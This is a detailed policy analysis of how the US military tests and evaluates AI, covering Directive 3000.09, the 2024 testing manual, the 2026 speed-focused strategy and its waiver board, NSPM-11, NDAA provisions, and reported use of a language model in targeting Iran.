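In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress required the department to report changes to Directive 3000.09. It also ordered a study of weaknesses in military AI and a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in AI models. The fiscal 2025 act required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which may eventually show how often the senior review takes place. Some of these provisions might have required programme managers to supply information, but none added a new test.

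A framework accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI in national security systems. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the AI in a realistic context, have it evaluated by people who hadn't helped develop it, and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations.

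Unlike the Director's manual, the framework sorted AI by what could go wrong. The language model that drafts a brigade's supply plans, which the manual leaves out, would probably have needed a realistic test and an independent evaluation if officers relied on it for decisions that put soldiers at risk. But the memorandum provided no money, and Biden had left office by the end of the 180 days it gave agencies to start. The government has since rescinded it. The memorandum grew out of a 2023 executive order on AI, and there is no clear sign that it was a response to the commission.

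### The commission's recommendations one by one

In the table below, "unproven" means that something similar happened but nothing firm connects it to the commission.

| Recommendation | What happened by the end of 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A framework and culture of continuous testing | The 2021 memorandum used similar wording, but the AI testing manual left out generative AI | Partly adopted |
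| Monitoring of AI in use | Promised in 2021, then required for weapons in 2023 and for other AI the manual covers in 2024 | Partly adopted |
| Test tools available across the department | The AI office and the Director's office built shared tools | Unproven |
| New or updated test ranges for AI | A proving ground opened at Eglin Air Force Base in 2022, but no rule required ranges for AI | Dropped from the rules |
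| New processes for writing requirements | The 2023 directive told two offices to work on testable requirements | Unproven |
| More research on testing AI | The Director's office paid for some, but new test methods had been a priority since 2012 | Unproven |
| Standards and metrics from NIST | Congress ordered a voluntary framework two months before the final report | Unproven |
| The Key Considerations | Congress cited them in 2022, for guidance that excludes national security systems | Adopted, but not for weapons |

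The commission may have influenced some of the changes in the unproven rows. Officials often take up an idea without crediting its source, and the commission had published interim proposals since 2020. It could also have helped officials get approval for things they already wanted to do. But the strict test is useful because the department would probably have done some of this anyway, as the 2012 directive and the Director's January 2021 plan suggest.

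The rules also changed well before practice did. In August 2024 the Defense Science Board was still recommending a move to continuous testing, and in March 2025 CNAS was still calling for a framework for safe and effective AI across the joint force.

### A contract for a vehicle detector

Suppose in early 2025 the Army buys the detector from a company and fits it to an armed drone whose operator chooses the targets. Directive 3000.09 and the new manual both apply, but neither contains a model contract, so the programme manager has to work out what the contract should require.

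The contract has to begin by defining what the detector will be used for, such as finding military trucks in daylight and at dusk, over farmland and woodland, from below 2,000 metres. Without this definition, nobody can tell when the Army has started using the detector for something else and needs to test it again.

Operational testers must be able to see the training data, so the company has to hand it over or let them inspect it. The company also has to explain where the footage came from and who labelled it. The Army needs the right to use the detector in later tests and on other aircraft. Courtney notes that the government often accepts a company's ordinary commercial licence, which can restrict a product to one programme, group of users or environment. A broader licence, known as government purpose rights, should allow use across the department. If the manager accepts the commercial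 terms, the Navy might have to negotiate again before it could try the detector.

The company should give testers a copy of the detector that they can run without its help, on footage it has never seen. Testers need the confidence score for each box as well as the box itself, because the scores can show that the detector nearly missed a truck. The contract should also permit attacks on the detector and let testers share the results with the Director's office. A licence that banned attempts to defeat the product would prevent testers from following the manual's rules on testing against attacks.

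The rules leave the manager to set the numbers in the retesting terms. Suppose the detector finds 92 per cent of trucks, and the contract lets the Army reject any update that finds fewer than 360 of 400 new ones. An update with a true detection rate of only 85 per cent would pass about once in 500 tries. An update as good as the original would fail about 6 per cent of the time, so the contract should allow a second test. With monthly updates, testers would have to film and label 4,800 trucks a year. Reusing the same 400 would be cheaper but would reveal information about the test to the company.

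The directive's reprogramming test also needs a deadline, since "rapidly" could mean hours or months. The manager might give the company 500 images of trucks in an unfamiliar camouflage and five days to deliver a retrained detector. Because that detector is a new version, it has to go through the 400-truck test too. Fast retraining won't help much if the Army can't complete that test quickly.

Many of these terms would have been sensible before 2020, and the 2012 directive already required retesting for weapons. The rules added the reprogramming test, the monitoring and the duty to show testers the training data. They provided no money for these additions, so the programme would have to pay for filming 4,800 trucks from its own budget.

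### What happened in the services

GAO found in 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance on how its components should buy AI. The pathway, which included a task to write standard contract language, was then about a year old. GAO concluded that the department was missing a chance to buy AI consistently and to address AI's particular difficulties. A manager buying the detector would therefore have had to put together terms like these largely alone. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

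Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, compared the Army, Navy and Air Force for the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition symposium. The Air Force had the most structured advice, a guidebook written with MIT, but it was voluntary and programme offices used it inconsistently. The Army tended to buy AI as part of a vehicle or aircraft, so the test plan depended more on the larger programme than on concerns specific to AI. The Navy was perhaps the most advanced in using AI, but had built its tools for war at sea.

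The paper's main finding on testing is that each service decides what evidence is enough. Each sets its own rules on statistical methods, sample sizes and which attacks to try, even for systems with similar risks. If the Air Force certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would not even have to read the evidence before testing the same software on ship turbines. The services also label data differently, which makes the problem worse because testers may have to reformat their own data before they can check another service's model.

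A common standard would save some of this work, but less than Courtney hopes. The Navy would still have to test the software on turbines, because a good result on aircraft engines is weak evidence of how it would perform on different machinery in salt air. But the Navy could reuse the Air Force's method, list of failures and record of how the model was built. Courtney proposes including such records in a standard package for each model, covering its training data, software components, attack tests and legal rights. The package would also give programme managers a list of things to ask for in a contract.

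Courtney also wants to match checks to the risk. Chatbots would get automated checks within 72 hours, logistics and intelligence tools would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them, and weapons would go through the full process. The principle is sound, but the brigade's supply-planning model would fall into the middle group even if officers relied on it in combat.

The paper deserves some caution because it relies on policies and published accounts instead of a sample of contracts, and it describes Task Force Lima as an Army effort when it belonged to the AI office. Courtney also warns that the manual's process could pass AI that is still vulnerable to deliberate attack. That is a fair concern about the manual's optional tests of the model alone, but the manual requires tests against attacks at a later stage.

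The wider rules for testing weapons have changed slowly too. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the department and the three military departments revise their policies to require early tester involvement, repeated testing and continuing user input. The audit covered weapons in general, but the commission had asked for much the same for AI in 2021. The department fully agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

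## When testing is treated as an obstacle to speed

A month after GAO recommended earlier and repeated testing, the department's leaders made speed their priority. The commission had argued in 2021 that the military needed new kinds of testing throughout an AI system's life. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also thought the old procedures were too slow for AI, but he wanted to remove them, get the technology to troops and improve it based on their experience.

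### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy, which Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try new AI, report back "within days not years" and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Seven projects were to lead the effort, and users of each were to give a first demonstration within six months. One was GenAI.mil, the service that gives staff access to commercial models.

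The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. It also names authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. It doesn't say which tests delayed which systems. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks". He had a point, because delay can also do harm, for example when analysts miss trucks while waiting for a vehicle detector.

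The memo told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that no act of Congress imposes, and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The under secretary is therefore responsible for a board that can excuse programmes from testing, while also overseeing developmental (early) testing and, since August 2025, the AI office, which promotes the technology. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". That fairly describes the board's power, but it is unclear how often the board has used it to waive a test.

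Hegseth also wanted the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". Deployment may have been slower. Hegseth said in the January speech that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil that month, but a notice on the Air Force's Personnel Center website announcing Grok and ChatGPT is dated September 1. The notice could have been posted some time after the launch.

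Thirty days is enough for a useful test if testers prepare in advance. Suppose a new language model will draft supply plans for a brigade, and testers have 299 new planning problems ready. If an officer needs half an hour to check each plan, four officers could check them all in about a week. If they found no dangerous flaws, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 in 100 of the model's plans for similar problems would have one. Testers would need new problems for the next model, because the supplier could have learned the old ones from the first test. The memo does not require such a test. The only benchmarks it orders for choosing models measure "model objectivity", by which Hegseth meant truthful answers without ideological "tuning".

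The strategy also gave the department until July 8 to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, so that a company's usage policy could not rule out a lawful military application. This could help testers, who would probably be allowed to attack a model and share what they found. But a company may restrict a use because it knows the model is unreliable there, and according to the legal commentary, the new terms shift the management of risk to the government. The department's own 2020 principles require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses". A contract for any lawful use doesn't define them, so someone in the department has to do so before testers can plan a realistic trial.

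### What the board can waive

The memo has no list of the rules the board may waive, but their legal basis settles most cases:

| Requirement | Basis | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A completed operational test and the Director's report before a major weapon enters full-rate production | Section 4171 | No |
| The Director's access to tests and records | Section 139 | No |
| Notice to Congress when the department waives Directive 3000.09 | Fiscal 2026 act | No |
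| Operational testing of software and rapid programmes | 2024 instruction | Yes, but legal rules on test plans and reports remain if the Director has designated the programme as major |
| Independent test data, trials with users, attacks and monitoring | 2024 AI manual | Yes |
| Testing and senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Probably, although the directive has its own waiver process for the senior review |
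| Advice on developmental testing and generative AI | Guidebooks and toolkits | There is nothing to waive |

The law therefore protects testing best where the military has bought the least AI. A fighter aircraft above the cost threshold must have an operational test whatever the board decides. If the Army buys the drone detector through a software programme, the detector doesn't ordinarily count as a major programme, whatever it costs, and the department itself wrote nearly all the rules for testing it. The Director could designate the programme as major, but the Director's office lost about half its staff in 2025 and would probably struggle to do this for more than a few AI projects.

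The requirement to test a detector has more protection at first if the detector is part of a major weapon. If the Army builds it into an expensive armed drone, the test required by law covers both. But the law requires that test only once, before full-rate production. When developers release a retrained detector a year later, the duty to test it comes mainly from the department's own instruction, manual and directive, and the board could waive it.

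There are fewer rules to waive for general-purpose models, because the AI manual leaves out generative AI. The general instruction on operational testing still applies to them unless the board decides otherwise. A careful programme manager could still test after a waiver, but would have to find the time and money while senior officials ranked AI projects by "speed and impact", as the strategy requires.

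### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directs them to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including all four parts of TEVV. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose framework had set minimum testing practices for high-impact uses.

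The memorandum's definitions set a high standard. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A drone-mounted detector that finds trucks in daylight, as its contract requires, could be reliable. To be robust, it would also have to cope with dusk or smoke, even if it was never intended for those conditions. The memorandum requires agencies to assure both qualities but sets no minimum for either.

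Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement could make tests more useful. If a supplier changed a language model, the brigade's earlier test results could become worthless, but the brigade should at least learn that it has a new version.

Four of the memorandum's orders bear directly on testing:

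| Order | Due in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | September 3 | No public sign of an updated version |
| Plan an AI test range, as part of a roadmap for computing | September 3 | Unclear |
| Revise procurement so that agencies get the newest models quickly | October 3 | Unclear |
| Submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI | October 3 | Unclear |

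The TEVV methods may exist even if nobody outside the government has seen them. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to two White House officials for review, after which they would be published only "where appropriate". The order requires only a plan for the test range, and the range itself depends on money that Congress would have to provide.

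The deadlines put adoption slightly ahead of testing. Agencies had to finish new procurement procedures on the same day that officials submitted the test methods for review, so the procedures could hardly draw on approved methods. The memorandum also gives the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, no role in writing the methods. The National Security Agency's expertise in protecting computer systems from attack will help testers look for poisoned data or stolen models, but it may not help them determine whether a supply plan gets fuel to the right battalion.

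In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials read the memorandum as fairly moderate. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, who worked on military technology policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust the administration to carry out the parts on accountability. Their reading fits the text, which is more careful than Hegseth's strategy. But that strategy is still in force, and it sets monthly speed targets for the department's AI projects but none for assurance.

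Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether the department had properly analysed how changes could increase risks to American troops. His office said he had also warned against any revision that shortened the time for testing. The department appears to have missed the deadline. That may have given it more time for analysis, but the reason for the delay is unclear.

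### What Congress has required and proposed

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains rules that the board cannot waive. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe the most important one for testing, section 1533. It requires a team led by the head of the AI office to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028.

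Many of today's models will be gone by the assessment deadline. If a supplier releases a new model every three months and the department adopts each one, the department will field about eight versions between the January 2026 strategy and that deadline. The framework will be useful only if the department can quickly reapply it to each new version. Congress set no passing score and left the department to decide how demanding the assessments should be for uses with different risks.

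An AI system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. GenAI.mil far exceeds that threshold, although many people may use it only to shorten memos. The duty to assess every major system would not cover a model that 30 officers used to choose targets. Basumallik and colleagues make the general point that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and they suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess such systems.

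Other sections protect particular sources of evidence. Section 1061 requires the department to send the congressional defense committees an unclassified notice, with its reasons, within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the department also may not abolish certain teams that attack its systems during operational tests without first giving Congress a specified certification. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI that covers threats such as poisoned training data.

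Congress has also helped speed things up. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the alternative test pathway for new capabilities as one way to promote new technology. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would revise that pathway, according to the contents list published by Bill Sponsor.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 bill on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing autonomous weapons and military AI. This would put those rules beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. The Director would have to ensure the systems work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and the department would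 have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. The administration had meanwhile proposed cutting the budget of the Director's office by two-thirds, and the testing requirement will achieve little if the office can't afford to check compliance.

The same draft could weaken independent testing of robots by giving the job of judging them to someone whose success depends on fielding them. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems whose commander, according to PolicyRisk's summary, would be their main operational test authority. The commander would also be responsible for preparing forces to use the systems and for how those forces use them. This arrangement would bring testers and users closer together, which the department's critics have long wanted.

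The House Armed Services Committee's draft has one section on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and another on updating the policy for autonomous systems. It is unclear which provisions will remain in the final bill. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that on November 30 officials planning a similar command still intended to discuss its legal authorities with Congress by the end of December. They also had a fallback in case Congress passed no legislation, so the robotics provisions had apparently not yet become law.

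### Whether delay is the greater risk

Hegseth justified the January strategy's approach in one sentence, telling the Department of War to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but by "imperfect alignment" he probably meant something broader than AI researchers would, such as any AI that doesn't yet behave exactly as the military would like.

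The memo doesn't set out a full argument for this sentence, but one can be put together from its other claims:

1. Military AI is a race, and the side that adopts and improves it faster will gain an important advantage.
2. Rivals are moving fast enough that delay could cost the United States that advantage.
3. Testing, certification and similar checks cause much of the delay.
4. Troops will notice most faults in fielded AI, and developers will fix them before they do serious harm.
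5. Delay can therefore be expected to do more harm than fielding imperfect AI.

The claim about a race is well supported for some kinds of warfare. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who was to set up the board, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The Defense Science Board's example of equipment for suppressing improvised bombs supports this. If testers take a month to approve each update, troops will always carry equipment designed for the bombs of a month earlier. The claim is much less convincing for software that drafts personnel reports, because no enemy is trying to keep up with it.

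Fielding AI sooner helps a rival only if the AI works. An opponent that skips testing may field AI a year earlier, but its soldiers may switch it off if it doesn't work. Dahm's 2010 warning about adversaries that don't require certification is a good reason to certify faster, but it isn't evidence that uncertified systems would win.

The memo offers no evidence for the claim that tests cause much of the delay. The 12-year average that GAO found for major programmes includes design, funding and manufacturing, and most military AI has not gone through that process. Some of the department's rules, such as the hardware purchasing rules that Task Force Lima criticised, do cause delay while adding little evidence about how well systems work. Removing those rules could speed up fielding and improve testing. The strategy would be stronger if it had distinguished such rules from tests.

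Even if all these claims were true, the conclusion would depend on what the AI is for. Suppose that testing a tool first would delay it by d weeks, and that each week of use is worth b. There is a probability p that the tool has a serious flaw, a probability c that the test would find it, and a loss L if nobody does. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, it makes sense to test first if:

p × c × L > b × d

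Suppose the brigade's planning model would save 100 hours of staff work a week, and a test would take four weeks. The delay costs 400 hours. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw and the test would find half of such flaws, then testing first is worthwhile when:

L > 400 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 16,000 hours

That is about eight years of one officer's work. A flaw in a tool for shortening memos would almost never do that much damage, so the brigade should start using it straight away. The brigade should wait for the test if a flaw in the tool could leave a battalion without fuel in battle, because the damage would be far greater.

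In wartime, fielding a useful tool a week sooner may save lives, so it can be right to accept a much larger risk. The strategy tells officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". In peacetime, this makes delay look more harmful than it is, even though that is when testing is safest and cheapest. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act took a more careful approach to security rules for AI contractors. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, it requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing the risks.

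### What troops will and won't notice

The best argument for fielding early is that users see far more cases than testers do. Suppose a language model makes a certain kind of serious error once in 10,000 answers. A test with 300 questions has about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. If staff ask the model 100,000 questions a day, the error will appear about ten times a day. Users also ask things that no tester would have thought of. The commission itself wanted monitoring to continue after deployment.

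But somebody has to notice the ten errors. An officer who asks for a summary because he has no time to read a long report is unlikely to discover that the summary left out a warning. With experience, users will correct the obvious mistakes first, but the convincing ones can remain.

Feedback can even push a system in the wrong direction. Analysts using the drone detector would complain about boxes around hay bales but rarely about missed trucks, because nothing on the screen marks them. If developers retrained the detector only on those complaints, it would learn to draw fewer boxes. It could then miss more trucks while the falling number of complaints made it seem to be improving. Developers could prevent this by having people watch a random sample of unmarked footage, but that is a test and would require time and funding.

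The strategy's measures of success have a similar weakness. The AI office must track how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and the department will base funding mainly on those figures. The detector will score well on usage if analysts trust it too much, and poorly if they switch it off after a few embarrassing mistakes, so a good detector might lose its funding. A careful measure of its effect on missions could correct both errors, but somebody would have to find out where the trucks really were.

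Peacetime use also doesn't test a system against an enemy. An opponent who has found a way to fool the detector has good reason to save it for a war. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego, in the letter to Hegseth, also warned that enemies could deliberately cause "hastily fielded systems" to injure allied troops or civilians so that host countries would restrict American bases. This scenario is speculative, but it shows how a failure can do harm far beyond the damage at the scene.

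It is also unclear who would be responsible for finding such problems. The Director's office judges operational tests but has lost staff. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and was also told to set up the board that waives requirements. The National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence share the job of supplying standard methods. The head of the AI office leads the team that will assess models. Under the strategy, that office must also measure how fast it deploys them, and it had filled few of its Responsible AI posts by February. None of these offices has a clear duty to decide whether the evidence for a particular model is good enough for a particular use.

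The military can field a system early and still test it properly if the system's early mistakes do little harm. The Army could give analysts the detector to help them decide where to look, while they continued to watch all the footage. This would give the Army experience with the detector and a record of what it missed. The Army would let the detector discard footage only after that record was large enough and included dusk and woodland. It would still be learning from use, but it would rely on the detector only as far as the evidence justified. The January strategy allows this approach but does not require it.

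### The reported use of a language model against Iran

The department has openly planned to use AI to choose targets, which is a much harder test of the strategy than using it to write memos. Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the January strategy, covers AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

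There is less evidence about what happened in the 2026 campaign against Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a recent push to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, which could refer to image detectors as easily as to a language model. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from a Russian state outlet, repeats earlier media reports that planners selected targets with the Maven Smart System, a military platform that grew out of Project Maven, running on Anthropic's model Claude. This may well be true, but the article is weak evidence for it because the outlet doesn't name its sources and Russia has an interest in how people see American strikes.

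Anthropic's dispute with the department doesn't settle the matter either. The company had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That refusal is consistent with the reported use, because a model that suggests targets to officers is not an autonomous weapon.

Several further conclusions would be guesses even if the report is accurate:

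- "Selecting targets" could mean that the model proposed them, ranked a list that analysts had made, or summarised intelligence about places already on the list.
- Nothing in these accounts shows that the model's output led to a particular strike, or that it made or prevented a mistake.
- Testers may have examined the system first and kept the results secret, so the lack of a public test report doesn't show that nobody tested it.
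- The department could have installed the model under older rules, so its use is not necessarily a result of the January strategy.

The general instruction on operational testing is probably the only rule that would have required a test of the language model, and the board can waive it. The AI manual would not have covered the model. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, and software that only recommends targets to people probably falls outside it. The law on major programmes would probably not have applied if the department bought the system as software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software behind a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. If the department adopted this proposal in its update of the directive, such a tool would need realistic tests and perhaps a senior review.

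A person would presumably have checked the model's suggestions, but how much that helps depends on the time available. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. Officers who examine each one carefully might catch 16 of the errors, leaving four. If the suggestions come so quickly that the officers have to hurry, they might catch only eight, leaving 12. Because the model is equally accurate in both cases, a test of the model alone would not reveal the difference, and neither would a test in which officers had as much time as they wanted.

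The campaign's outcome can't show whether the model was ready. An operation may have succeeded despite bad suggestions that officers rejected, and a mistaken strike may have had nothing to do with AI. To judge the model, investigators would need a record of what it suggested, what the officers changed and what was at each site. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would be most useful if they also covered software that only advises, because the military is most likely to be using language models in that role now.
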